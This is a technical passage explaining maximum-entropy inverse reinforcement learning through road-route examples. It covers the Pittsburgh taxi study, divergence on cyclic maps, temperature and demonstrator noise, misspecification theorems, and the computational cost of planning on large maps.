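Line 1 gives the destination a Z of 1 because a driver who has arrived has one path left, the empty one, and its reward is zero. After k sweeps of line 2, Z(s) is the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths that reach the destination within k steps. On the three-route map, the first sweep gives 0.5032 at the junction but only 0.0498 at home, since the direct road is the only one-step path from home to work. The second sweep adds the paths through the junction:

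Z(home) = e⁻¹ × 0.5032 + e⁻³ = 0.1851 + 0.0498 = 0.2349

Line 3 then gives the road to the junction a probability of 0.1851/0.2349 = 0.788, as before. Lines 4 to 6 run the forward sweep described earlier, which computes the expected visits used in the gradient.

The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper differs from this one in two places. First, it starts with Z = 1 in every state, although the text describes working back from the terminal states. This does no harm if the sums converge and N is large, but after too few sweeps the algorithm counts paths that have not reached a terminal state as if they had. Second, the indices in line 5 appear to be swapped, because the line multiplies the traffic on a segment by the probability of moving into that segment rather than out of it.

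The connection with soft value iteration appears when we take logarithms in line 2:

log Z(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Z(s′)

log Z(s) = log Σ exp(log Z(s,a))

If we write Q for log Z(s,a) and V for log Z(s), these are the two steps of soft value iteration with τ = 1 and γ = 1. Line 3 becomes exp(Q − V), the soft policy. (This match needs deterministic roads; with random outcomes, the algorithm's frequencies are only approximate.)

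The exponentiated form makes the equations for Z linear, but Z can underflow. If a segment's soft value is too low, its Z rounds to zero and line 3 divides zero by zero. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) computes all its values as logarithms for this reason.

Z depends on the destination, so the backward pass must run again for each new one. If each of the 1,850 training trips had its own destination and needed 200 sweeps over 900,000 actions, one gradient would require about 330 billion action updates. Ziebart and colleagues reduced this computation by considering only some of the paths, which affects how we should interpret their results.

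### A soft choice between hard values

They compared their model with an action-based model that also gives every road some probability but plans differently. It first computes the optimal action values Q\* with an ordinary hard planner, then assumes that the driver chooses with probabilities

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q\*(s,a)/τ)

Ramachandran and Amir used this rule as a likelihood in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They wrote 1/τ as α and described it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They computed a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single best reward. Neu and Szepesvári used the same rule in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first appeared in 2007), but chose the reward that minimised the squared difference between predicted and observed action frequencies.

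The rule assumes that the driver may make a mistake now but will choose perfectly afterwards. This is the maximum backup from the earlier comparison. On the three-route map at τ = 1, the driver heads for the junction with probability 0.731, and the route probabilities are 0.534 via a, 0.197 via b and 0.269 direct.

The direct road and the route via b have the same length but different probabilities, because the rule assigns the junction the value of its best road, −1, while the log-sum-exp of its two roads is −0.687. In the soft model these two numbers are equal and cancel along a route. Here the difference of 0.313 remains, and it multiplies the probability of every route through the junction by exp(−0.313) = 0.731, relative to a route that avoids it. A route through ten such junctions would therefore be 0.731¹⁰ = 0.044 times as likely as an equally long road with no junctions.

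Ziebart and colleagues call this effect label bias, a term from research on models that label sequences, such as the words of a sentence. The action-based model divides probability among paths only where they separate, so it can make different predictions for the same roads in opposite directions. If the driver returns home along the same three routes, all three separate at work, and the rule gives 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The model predicts a 27% share for the direct road in the morning and 21% in the evening, although its length relative to the others has not changed.

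In the action-based model, the most probable route may not even be the best one. If road b is shortened to length 1, both routes through the junction have length 2, while the direct road has length 2.5. The action-based model gives each of the shorter routes a probability of 0.311 and the direct road 0.378. The soft model gives each of the shorter routes 0.384 and the direct road 0.233.

Whether this is a fault depends on the map. Giving equal probability to equally long routes makes sense when drivers see them as different routes. But if a mapmaker records the two lanes of road b as separate roads, the soft model predicts that more drivers will head towards the junction, as an earlier example showed. The action-based model still predicts that 73.1% will, because an extra copy of a road doesn't change the best value.

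The action-based likelihood is also harder to maximise. Q\* is the largest total reward over many paths, and each total is linear in θ, so Q\* is convex in θ. It enters the log-likelihood with a plus sign, so the log-likelihood can have several separate peaks. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues named this as a main weakness of the action-based model in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a 2009 review of their work. The soft model avoids this problem on a road map, where its log-likelihood is concave.

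### How well the models predicted the taxis

The researchers gave each model the start and destination of each test trip and asked for a route. They also tested maximum margin planning, which chooses weights that make the demonstrated route score better than the alternatives by a margin, and a baseline that picks the fastest route based on typical road speeds.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log probability |
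|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum-entropy model's advantage is statistically significant at the 1% level on every measure. The advantage is modest, however. The model matched at least 90% of the driver's route on about 190 more of the 7,403 trips than the action-based model's most likely route did, and on about 730 more than the fastest route did. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning what drivers care about, which the action-based model also did.

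The two action-based rows help separate the effects of label bias. They use the same learned weights, but one predicts the most probable route and the other predicts the highest-reward route. Predicting the highest-reward route increases matched distance by 0.44 percentage points. The remaining gap of 1.05 points to the maximum-entropy model must come from differences in the weights, since that model's most probable route is always its highest-reward route.

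The difference in log probability looks more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, a typical trip had a probability of about 1 in 940 under the maximum-entropy model and 1 in 2,700 under the action-based one. But the paper is inconsistent about which trips these averages cover, giving the training set in the text and withheld trips in the caption.

The learned weights are easier to interpret when converted into time, with a mile of interstate set to the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. On that scale, each road segment carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds on top of its other penalties, which discourages routes made of many short roads. The conversion shows the trade-offs between features but discards the overall size of the weights, which indicates how consistently the drivers followed their preferences.

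Follow-up work added information about the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. According to the 2009 review, the model then matched 82.6% of the distance overall, and at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. The fastest-route baseline scored 72.5% and 44.0%, close to its earlier scores, so most of the gain probably came from the new features. Models that learned separate turn frequencies for each destination area matched only about 62% of the distance. They had to learn many frequencies from sparse data, whereas a reward uses the same weights across the whole map.

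### Guessing the destination

Because the model gives probabilities, it can also work backwards from part of a trip to its likely destination. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each destination is proportional to

P(destination) × exp(reward from A to B) × Z(B) / Z(A)

where both Z values are computed for that destination. The last two factors give the probability that a driver going there would start with this path.

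For example, suppose the driver on the three-route map is equally likely to be going to work or to a shop at the junction. A driver going to the shop always takes the road to the junction, while a driver going to work takes it with probability 0.788. Once the driver takes that road, the probability that the driver is going to work falls from 0.5 to 0.788/1.788 ≈ 0.44.

In one Pittsburgh example, a taxi with five possible destinations had started out westward, a very inefficient way to reach three of them. The model divided nearly all the probability between the other two, mainly according to how often drivers went to each. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed this into a system that predicts a driver's next turn, route or destination.

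### Only reasonably good paths

In the taxi experiment, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the likelihood within a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than over all paths up to some length. They say that this made the computation much faster and limited the number of cycles. They do not say how they chose the paths or how many there were. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the 2008 approach as reranking a small set of candidate routes, and rejects it for Google Maps because the route a driver took is often missing from such a set.

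Restricting the class of paths changes the probabilities even when the costs stay the same. If the class on the three-route map contains only the route via a and the direct road, Z falls from 0.2349 to 0.1851, and the probability of the route via a rises from 0.576 to 0.731. The log probabilities in the table are therefore hard to compare unless both models were defined over the same set of paths, which the paper does not specify.

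The fitted weights change too, in a direction that depends on which paths are missing. In the earlier example, the best w was 1.540 for ten trips, seven via a, two via b and one direct. If the class leaves out the route via b, the analyst has to drop the two trips that used it, and w rises to log 7 = 1.946. If there is also a fourth route of length 5 that the driver never takes, w is 1.614 when the class includes all four routes and 1.540 when it leaves out only the fourth. Leaving out bad routes removes the evidence that drivers avoid them, so drivers look less sensitive to cost than they are.

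This problem affects the high match rates less, because they depend only on how the model's top-ranked route compares with the route the driver took. But the model's weights came from this restricted procedure, so the match rates don't show how well the full sum over paths would have worked in Pittsburgh.

### When the sum over paths is infinite

A map with cycles also has infinitely many paths to sum over, because a driver can always go round again. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that without discounting, the full sum Z can then be infinite even though every step has negative reward.

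Suppose a junction has two loops round the block, each costing 0.5, and an exit road to work costing 1. There are 2ᵏ different paths with k loops, and each contributes e⁻¹ × e^(−0.5k) to the sum. Every additional loop doubles the number of paths but multiplies the contribution of each by only 0.61, so the total for k loops grows by a factor of 2e^(−0.5) = 1.21 each time. The sum has no limit. If each loop costs 1 instead, the factor is 2e⁻¹ = 0.74, and the sum converges:

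Z = e⁻¹ / (1 − 0.736) = 1.392

The sum is finite only when the cost per loop exceeds log 2 = 0.693. Even a finite sum does not guarantee sensible behaviour. The modelled driver makes 2.8 loops on average before leaving for work at a cost of 1, and 0.04 at a cost of 4. Loops hardly matter when costs are high enough. In the small cyclic network of *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019), for example, paths with two or more cycles have a total probability of 0.0009.

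For a whole map, let M be a matrix with exp(r) in row i and column j when a move leads from segment i to segment j, leaving out the destination. Let b hold exp(r) for the moves that lead straight to the destination. Line 2 of the algorithm then reads Z = MZ + b, and repeating it adds up the series

Z = b + Mb + M²b + …

The series converges if the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1. The Google Maps paper proves that the training loss is finite below this threshold and infinite above it. As with the loops, it explains, the number of paths grows with each additional step while each path's contribution shrinks. If every segment had three exits of equal cost, each exit would have to cost more than log 3, or about 1.10 units of reward at τ = 1, for the series to converge. On a map without cycles the series has finitely many terms, so the values always exist, as *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation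 of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) notes.

### Detecting and avoiding divergence

An infinite sum does not always produce an obvious error. In the example with loops of cost 0.5, solving the linear equation directly gives Z = e⁻¹/(1 − 1.213) = −1.73. A sum of exponentials cannot be negative, but a program will catch the problem only if it checks the sign of Z.

With repeated sweeps, V keeps increasing by about log 1.213 = 0.193 per sweep, but the policy converges to a probability of one half for each loop and zero for the exit. An analyst who stops when the policy stops changing, which is a sensible test in discounted problems, would conclude that the planner had converged. The forward pass would then never finish, because the modelled driver never reaches the destination.

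Before planning, an analyst can quickly check whether the entries in every row of M add up to less than 1. If they do, the largest eigenvalue is also below 1. Some maps fail this test even though the sum over paths is finite, so an analyst whose map fails should compute the eigenvalue itself.

The best-fitting weights cannot lie beyond the threshold, because as the costs fall towards it, the soft value of the start grows without limit and the log-likelihood falls without limit. Ziebart and colleagues make a similar point, that demonstrations which end after finitely many steps lead to weights with a finite Z. However, a gradient step can still jump over the threshold during the search. The Google Maps paper proves that, for linear rewards, the weights with a finite Z form an open convex set, so an analyst can start with high costs and shorten any step that leaves the set. In the paper's experiments,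 the loss sometimes spiked when rewards came close to zero, but careful starting weights, step sizes and stopping rules kept this under control.

Transport researchers, who call soft planning on a road network recursive logit, often allow only negative terms in the reward and add a large penalty for U-turns. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, objects that this does not guarantee convergence and prevents the model from learning that people like a feature of a street. Discounting guarantees convergence, but a strong discount makes the modeled drivers short-sighted, which Oyama considers unlikely on ordinary trips.

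Oyama solves this by limiting the number of moves to T. The traveller may be at a place after t moves only if the destination is at most T − t moves away. The planner works backwards from move T, so every sum is finite whatever the weights. In a study of pedestrians in a city centre, Oyama used this method to estimate a positive effect of street greenery in a case where the ordinary model broke down.

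Even with the limit, the model predicts circling when the costs are too low. If the driver at the junction may make at most nine loops costing 0.5 each, the model predicts six on average. But that number is finite, so the analyst can compare it with the recorded trips, and the gradient will raise the cost of a loop. The choice of T also affects the estimates, since it determines which paths the model treats as alternatives to the observed ones. Oyama therefore recommends basing T on the detours in the data.

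## Demonstrators with different noise: what the temperature does

The Pittsburgh study pooled trips from 25 taxi drivers and fitted them all with a temperature of τ = 1. Some drivers probably chose more consistently than others, but nobody measured the difference. The choice of τ has no effect in some fits, while in others it changes the trade-offs that the analyst infers.

### The scaling identity

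Divide both equations of soft value iteration by τ:

Q(s,a)/τ = r(s,a)/τ + γ E V(s′)/τ

V(s)/τ = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

These are the soft Bellman equations for a problem with reward r/τ and temperature 1, and their solutions are Q/τ and V/τ. The policy exp((Q − V)/τ) is the same in both problems. An agent with reward r and temperature τ therefore behaves exactly like an agent with reward r/τ and temperature 1, for any map and discount factor.

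This is why the route data determined only the ratio w/τ. For the ten trips on the three-route map, the fitted penalty w is 0.770 at τ = 0.5, 1.540 at τ = 1 and 3.081 at τ = 2. The log-likelihood is −8.19 in all three cases, and the predictions are the same. Many papers fix τ in advance, which here affects neither the quality of the fit nor the predictions.

### When the temperature matters

The identity needs a reward that can grow or shrink freely. A penalty on large weights takes that freedom away. Suppose the analyst subtracts w²/2 from the log-likelihood of the ten trips, as one might with so small a sample:

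| τ | w without penalty | w with penalty | w/τ with penalty | Predicted share via a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.770 | 0.690 | 1.381 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.540 | 1.070 | 1.070 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 3.081 | 1.148 | 0.574 | 0.47 |

At a high temperature, the model can explain consistent choices only with a large w, which the penalty discourages. The driver took the route via a on 70% of trips, so the fit at τ = 2 is poor. A Bayesian prior on the weights has the same effect as the penalty.

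τ also matters when the analyst knows the size of one part of the reward. Suppose the direct road charges a toll of $1 and the reward is in dollars. The driver went via b twice as often as direct, and the toll is the only difference between those two routes, so 1/τ = log 2 and τ is $1.44. The choice between roads a and b gives w/τ = log 3.5, so a unit of length costs the driver $1.81. Harold Zurcher's replacement invoices did the same job in the bus-engine study. The answer is only as good as the assumption that nothing else distinguishes the two routes.

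Anyone who reuses a fitted reward also needs the temperature at which it was fitted. Fitting at τ = 1 gives w = 1.540 and a 70% share for the route via a, but using the same w in a planner at τ = 2 gives a predicted share of 52%. This problem doesn't arise with a hard planner, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is optimal.

Finally, τ changes how quickly the outer loop converges. The gradient in w is proportional to 1/τ and the curvature to 1/τ². With a step size of 1, each step near the solution multiplies the error by 0.79 at τ = 1, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 30 steps. The same reduction takes about 128 steps at τ = 2 and 4 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.25 the steps overshoot and the search diverges. Changing the step size fixes this, so the effect is on computing time, not on what can be learned from the data.

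### Two drivers and one fit

In the remaining case, that of the taxi study, several people share a reward but have different temperatures. Suppose two drivers contribute the same number of trips and both have w = 1. The careful driver has τ = 1/3 and the erratic one has τ = 2, so their ratios w/τ are 3 and 0.5.

The careful driver takes one of the longer routes on 9.1% of trips and the erratic one on 54.8%, for an average of 31.9%. A single fit must match this average, so 2e^−x = 0.319/0.681 and x = 1.45. This differs from both drivers' ratios and from their mean, 1.75. The fitted model gives each driver a 68% chance of going via a, but the true figures are 91% for the careful driver and 45% for the erratic one.

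If length is the only feature, pooling may not matter to an analyst who wants the reward and not the predictions, since the sign of w is right and its scale was arbitrary. Pooling does more harm when there are two features. Suppose both drivers also dislike the direct road itself by 1 unit, as much as they dislike one unit of length.

| | Via a | Via b | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
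| Erratic driver | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Pooled record | 0.728 | 0.177 | 0.094 |

The pooled fit gives weights of 1.413 for length and 0.631 for the direct road, a ratio of 0.45 when the true ratio is 1. Almost all the trips on the two longer routes come from the erratic driver, who divides them fairly evenly, so the direct road looks less objectionable than it is. The estimate for length stays high because the careful driver makes many trips via a. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error, because two weights are enough to reproduce all three pooled shares exactly.

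An analyst can detect the problem if the data record who drove each trip. In the one-feature example, fitting a separate ratio for each driver raises the expected log-likelihood by 0.13 per trip, or about 13 units for 50 trips from each driver. Without driver labels, the pooled shares look just like those of one moderately noisy driver.

The same difficulty arises when one person gives several kinds of evidence. Someone may steer erratically but judge carefully which of two finished trips was better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a 2025 paper, describes six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, within one framework of noisy choice. Combining these types requires judging how noisy each one is.

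### Estimating a temperature

The direct remedy is to give each demonstrator i a coefficient βᵢ = 1/τᵢ and fit these together with the shared weights θ. By the scaling identity, the planner can run at temperature 1 with the reward βᵢθ. For undiscounted trips on a deterministic map, the slope of demonstrator i's log-likelihood per trip in βᵢ is

θ·(μ_E,i − μ(πᵢ))

so the best βᵢ makes the modelled driver collect the same average reward as the real one. One coefficient must be fixed, or the length of θ must be, because doubling every βᵢ and halving θ changes nothing. For the 25 taxi drivers and 22 features this would mean 46 free parameters, compared with 550 if each driver had a separate set of weights. The price is a planning run for every driver at each outer step. The likelihood is also no longer concave in all the parameters at once, since it depends on the product of βᵢ and θ.

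A temperature for each state is harder to estimate. Choose any positive function τ(s) and any V(s), and the reward

r(s,a) = τ(s) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E V(s′)

makes the observed policy soft-optimal with those temperatures, by the same argument as for a single τ. So choices cannot reveal where a driver is noisy unless the analyst restricts the reward.

Even with a restricted reward, noise and preference can be hard to tell apart. The driver who went seven times via a, twice via b and once direct might have an extra dislike of the direct road, worth 0.693. A penalty on length alone gives the same shares if w = 1.253 and the temperature is 1 at the junction and 0.68 at home. The two explanations fit trips on the original map equally well, but if road a closes, the first predicts that two-thirds of trips will go via b and the second predicts half.

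A different approach is to estimate the noise while the reward is known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave each demonstrator a reward to pursue, fitted β to the resulting behaviour by maximum likelihood, and then used that β to infer unknown rewards. Because θ is known during calibration, only β has to be estimated. In simulation, four calibration rewards with five demonstrations each gave estimates of β with a mean error of 0.054.

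Ghosal and colleagues admit that the method assumes one can get a person to adopt a given reward. It also assumes that people are as noisy when pursuing a stated goal as when pursuing their own. As an alternative, they suggest averaging over unknown rewards, which would again require a fixed scale.

### Why assuming too little noise is worse

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on grids of 10 by 10 cells in four colours, where the reward for landing on each colour was unknown. A simulated demonstrator gave five demonstrations, and the algorithm computed a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards. They ran the algorithm with the calibrated β, a default β of 1 and the true β. When the demonstrator was very noisy, the calibrated β did much better than the default and about as well as the true β.

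This seems to conflict with the scaling identity, but every candidate reward was a vector of length 1. The algorithm could not account for a noisy demonstrator by shrinking the reward, so a wrong β had to show up somewhere else. (As printed, their soft value also weights the entropy bonus by 1 whatever β is, so it matches soft value iteration exactly only at β = 1.)

Overestimating β, and so assuming too little noise, did serious harm. Underestimating β made the learned reward values less accurate but did little harm to the behaviour planned from them.

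Suppose an analyst using the three-route map thinks it equally likely that a driver dislikes length (w = 1) or likes it (w = −1), and then sees one trip via b. This trip has probability 1/(e^β + 2) under the first hypothesis and 1/(e^−β + 2) under the second. At β = 1 these are 0.212 and 0.422, so the probability that the driver dislikes length falls from 0.5 to 0.33. At β = 5 they are 0.0066 and 0.498, and it falls to 0.013. If the driver does dislike length and took b carelessly, the analyst who assumes β = 5 has almost ruled out the correct hypothesis after one trip.

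Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the demonstrator never errs, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β, although a low β leaves the analyst less sure of it. When no good estimate of β is available, they advise erring on the low side.

Some noise helps the analyst estimate w. A perfectly consistent driver on the three-route map goes via a for every positive w, so the analyst can learn only the sign of w from the trips. If the analyst knows τ and w is 1, then 100 trips give a standard error for w of about 0.40 at τ = 2 and 0.11 at τ = 0.37, which is close to the lowest possible at any τ. At τ = 0.1 the driver takes a longer route about once in 11,000 trips, and the analyst learns little more from 100 trips than that w is positive.

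Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern for other departures from optimal behaviour. They simulated demonstrators by altering parts of the Bellman equation, such as the discount, the transition probabilities or the maximum, and ran exact Bayesian inference on 20 random problems with ten states each and 64 candidate rewards. Every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting at which behaviour revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did.

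The same effect appeared in a driving simulator where a car had to merge into traffic and the algorithm had to infer which of four candidate rewards the driver was following. Assigning equal probability to all four gives a log loss of 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the loss was 1.383, so the algorithm learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss was 0.690. The far-sighted driver merged in the same way under all four rewards, whereas the short-sighted one left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed. An algorithm has to know how the driver plans to benefit from such differences.

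### Which errors are harmless in theory

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far a demonstrator can differ from the assumed model before the reward inferred from unlimited data is wrong. Their main criterion is that the inferred reward must rank all policies by expected return in the same order as the true reward does.

For soft policies, they prove that a wrong temperature always passes this test, even if the true temperature differs for each possible reward. This follows from the scaling identity, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking. They also prove the converse, which is more surprising. For any other kind of demonstrator who gives every action some probability, the inferred ranking is wrong for at least one reward.

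They also consider a weaker criterion, which requires only the right optimal policies. A model that makes a soft choice between hard values, like the action-based model in the taxi study, satisfies it for any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. Soft value iteration has no such guarantee because the soft policy's most probable action need not be the best one. If two routes of length 2 go through a junction and a direct road has length 1.9, the soft policy at w = τ = 1 takes the junction with probability 0.64. An analyst using this model may therefore infer that a demonstrator who usually takes the direct road has a special liking for it.

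A wrong discount factor fails both tests, however small the error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the learned reward can be from the true one. They remove potential shaping and similar harmless differences from each reward, scale what remains to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. Zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they point in opposite directions. They show that no bound below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, can be guaranteed for any two different discount factors in any problem where actions affect what happens next.

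A strange reward on the three-route map shows how this can happen. Suppose a driver has a discount factor of 0.9 and these rewards:

| Road | Length reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | −1 | 899 |
| Road a | −1 | −1001 |
| Road b | −2 | −1002 |
| Direct | −3 | −3 |

The true reward is the length reward plus shaping from a potential of 1,000 at the junction. At γ = 0.9 the bonus on entering the junction cancels the penalty on leaving it, so the driver behaves as if only length mattered. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.91 fits a penalty on length to this behaviour. But at 0.91 the bonus and penalty no longer cancel, and the true reward ranks the direct road (−3) above the route via a (−11.91), while the length reward ranks the route via a higher.

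Inference is just as sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose a passenger gains 1,000 when a ferry is slow and loses 1,000 when it is fast, with equal chances. These payoffs average to zero, so they don't affect the choice of route. But if the analyst thinks the ferry is slow 51% of the time, the analyst will calculate an average gain of 20.

Few people have rewards like these, which limits what the theorems imply for practice. Suppose the driver with γ = 0.9 cares only about length, with w = τ = 1. An analyst who assumes the same but plans with γ = 1 estimates w as 1.03. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, though the restriction must not exclude the true reward. That seems a reasonable assumption for a method that learns weights on a few known features, but it is harder to defend for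 one that learns a separate number for every state and action.

A further theorem, which covers small errors in the observed policy, including sampling error, shows that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees that similar policies come from similar rewards. For example, two drivers who hardly care about length, one with w = 0.01 and the other with w = −0.01, take the route via a on 33.6% and 33.1% of trips. After 45,000 trips the standard error is still half the gap, yet the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. If one reward were mistaken for the other, either driver would lose very little by their own measure, but a hard planner given the wrong sign would always take the longest route.

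### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They first show that when actions are continuous, one can construct, for any data set, a demonstrator very close to the assumed model who makes the inferred reward badly wrong. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because the construction changes behaviour at exactly the recorded actions.

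They then assume that the log-probability of every action, under both the true and the assumed policy, is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. They also assume that the data single out one best reward. Under these conditions,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[ KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy) ]

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector, θ* is the true one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in a state, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of the human then gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

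The concavity condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. On the three-route map, the probability of heading for the junction is (e^w + 1)/(e^w + 2) at τ = 1. Its logarithm is convex in w when w is below 0.35, even though the log-probability of every complete route is concave. Hong and colleagues also give a navigation example in which the condition fails, and they expect weaker conditions to be enough.

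For a wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most a constant times the size of the error, but the constant can be very large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, a true discount of 0.99 and an assumed one of 0.98, the bound is 200, which allows almost any disagreement between the policies. The experiments are more informative. They used three small grids where a simulated demonstrator could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to a larger one. The demonstrators either discounted too heavily or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

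Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Penalties as far apart as w = 1 and w = 3 can rank policies identically, and the close values 0.01 and −0.01 rank them in opposite orders. They also point out that the data rarely determine a single best reward. Both objections are sound, but they matter less in the grid experiments, where only one number was unknown and the nearby reward of 1 fixed its scale. The two papers differ mostly on which rewards an analyst has to consider.

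### Systematic mistakes

The temperature τ describes errors that are independent from one choice to the next and become rarer as they lose more reward. People also make the same mistake repeatedly, and an objection to this model is that no value of τ can represent such a habit.

The objection is logically correct, and a small change to the map shows that the consequences can be serious. If the roads from the junction to work have lengths 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, the direct road, of length 3, becomes by far the best route. A short-sighted driver with w = τ = 1 compares only the next road, and takes the short one to the junction on 88% of trips. The average trip has length 5.00, which is longer than the 4.67 that would result from choosing among the three routes at random. An analyst who assumes ordinary soft planning must therefore conclude that the driver enjoys distance, with w = −0.23.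 Assuming another temperature multiplies this estimate by a positive constant, so it cannot change the sign. An analyst who assumes that the driver plans with γ = 0 recovers w = 1.

Across their simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating biased demonstrators as merely noisy damaged reward inference. The inferred rewards could be worse than the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data. Knowing the type of bias often improved inference greatly, even when the analyst assumed the wrong strength. For a short-sighted demonstrator, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped.

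Their test put the noisy model at a disadvantage, though. It used β = 10, a low temperature, for every demonstrator, and the noisy planner backed up the Boltzmann average of the Q-values instead of the log-sum-exp. Part of the harm may therefore have come from overconfidence rather than from the noisy model itself.

Ghosal and colleagues' experiments calibrating β on biased demonstrators support this reading. One simulated demonstrator was both short-sighted and inclined to judge a trip by its best moment. They measured regret on a scale where 0 matches planning with the true reward and 1 matches acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a calibrated β and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias, with standard errors of about 0.1. So calibration appears to have removed most of the avoidable loss without any knowledge of the bias.

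Tuning β did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about chance events. At extreme settings of that bias, no candidate reward came close to the observed behaviour at any β, and the best β changed from one reward to the next, so a value learned in calibration did not carry over. With extremely short-sighted demonstrators, the noisy model fitted the behaviour well, but it fitted nearly as well under the wrong rewards.

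On the altered map, calibration would at least fail safely. A driver told to minimise length who keeps choosing the long way round does worse than chance, so the best non-negative β is zero, which means ignoring the trips. Calibrating the temperature adjusts how much to trust a demonstrator, but it cannot correct for choices that consistently go against the goal.

There is little evidence from real people. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven participants to pursue five stated rewards on the coloured grid, through an interface that moved six steps a second and kept sliding if they hesitated. For each reward, the researchers calibrated β on the other four. Calibration improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons between two finished trips (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. All 35 trials came from the same seven people, so the first p-value overstates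 the evidence if the test treated the trials as independent. The benefit was clearest when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because with a calibrated β it could take into account that the demonstrations were unreliable.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They then tried to infer the pad's position using a series of models ranging from near-optimal play to that policy. The inferred position grew steadily more accurate as the models approached the human policy. This suggests that partial improvements to a model can help, but the reward was a single number, and the series ended at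 the exact human policy, which no analyst would have.

A learner that relies only on a preference for simple explanations cannot learn both the bias and the reward from the same demonstrations, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite. Learning both requires outside information, such as a calibration task, a second environment or a limit on the form of the reward.

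A limited reward also makes a bad model of the human easier to detect. On the altered map, the best fit with a penalty on length predicts shares of 0.35 for the route via a, 0.44 for the route via b and 0.22 for the direct route. The short-sighted driver's true shares are 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12, and a hundred trips would be more than enough to reveal the mismatch. If the analyst instead lets every road have its own reward, the soft planner reproduces the driver's shares exactly, and the analyst cannot tell from the recorded trips that the driver was looking only one road ahead.

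## Large maps and neural reward functions: making the planning step affordable

Two sweeps solve the planning problem on the three-route map. A city map can need hundreds of sweeps over more than a hundred thousand road segments, and the analyst has to repeat them for every destination and every change to the reward.

### Where the time goes

In one sweep, soft value iteration goes through every state, every action in that state and every successor the action might lead to. The number of updates is therefore

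states × actions per state × successors per action

Planning on a road map takes fairly little computation because each move has only one successor. If a move could end in any of four places, every sweep would take four times as many updates. The total number of updates in an IRL run is the number per sweep multiplied by the number of sweeps, the number of destinations in each gradient step and the number of gradient steps.

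*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Its test region has 124,402 road segments, with room for 4.9 exits per segment, so one sweep takes about 610,000 updates. The average recorded drive covers about 100 segments, and values spread back from the destination by one segment per sweep, so suppose the planner makes 200 sweeps. Each gradient step used eight trips, and the longer training runs took 40,000 steps. If every trip has its own destination, the total is

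610,000 × 200 × 8 × 40,000 ≈ 39 trillion updates

The forward pass that computes visitation frequencies adds to the computation. A graphics processor can update many segments at once, but the sweeps must run one after another.

Trips to the same destination can share a backward pass, which reduces computation without approximation because the planner needs to run only once per destination. The Google Maps study suggests this for future work but notes the drawback that the trips in each gradient step would then be more alike.

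### A neural network as the reward

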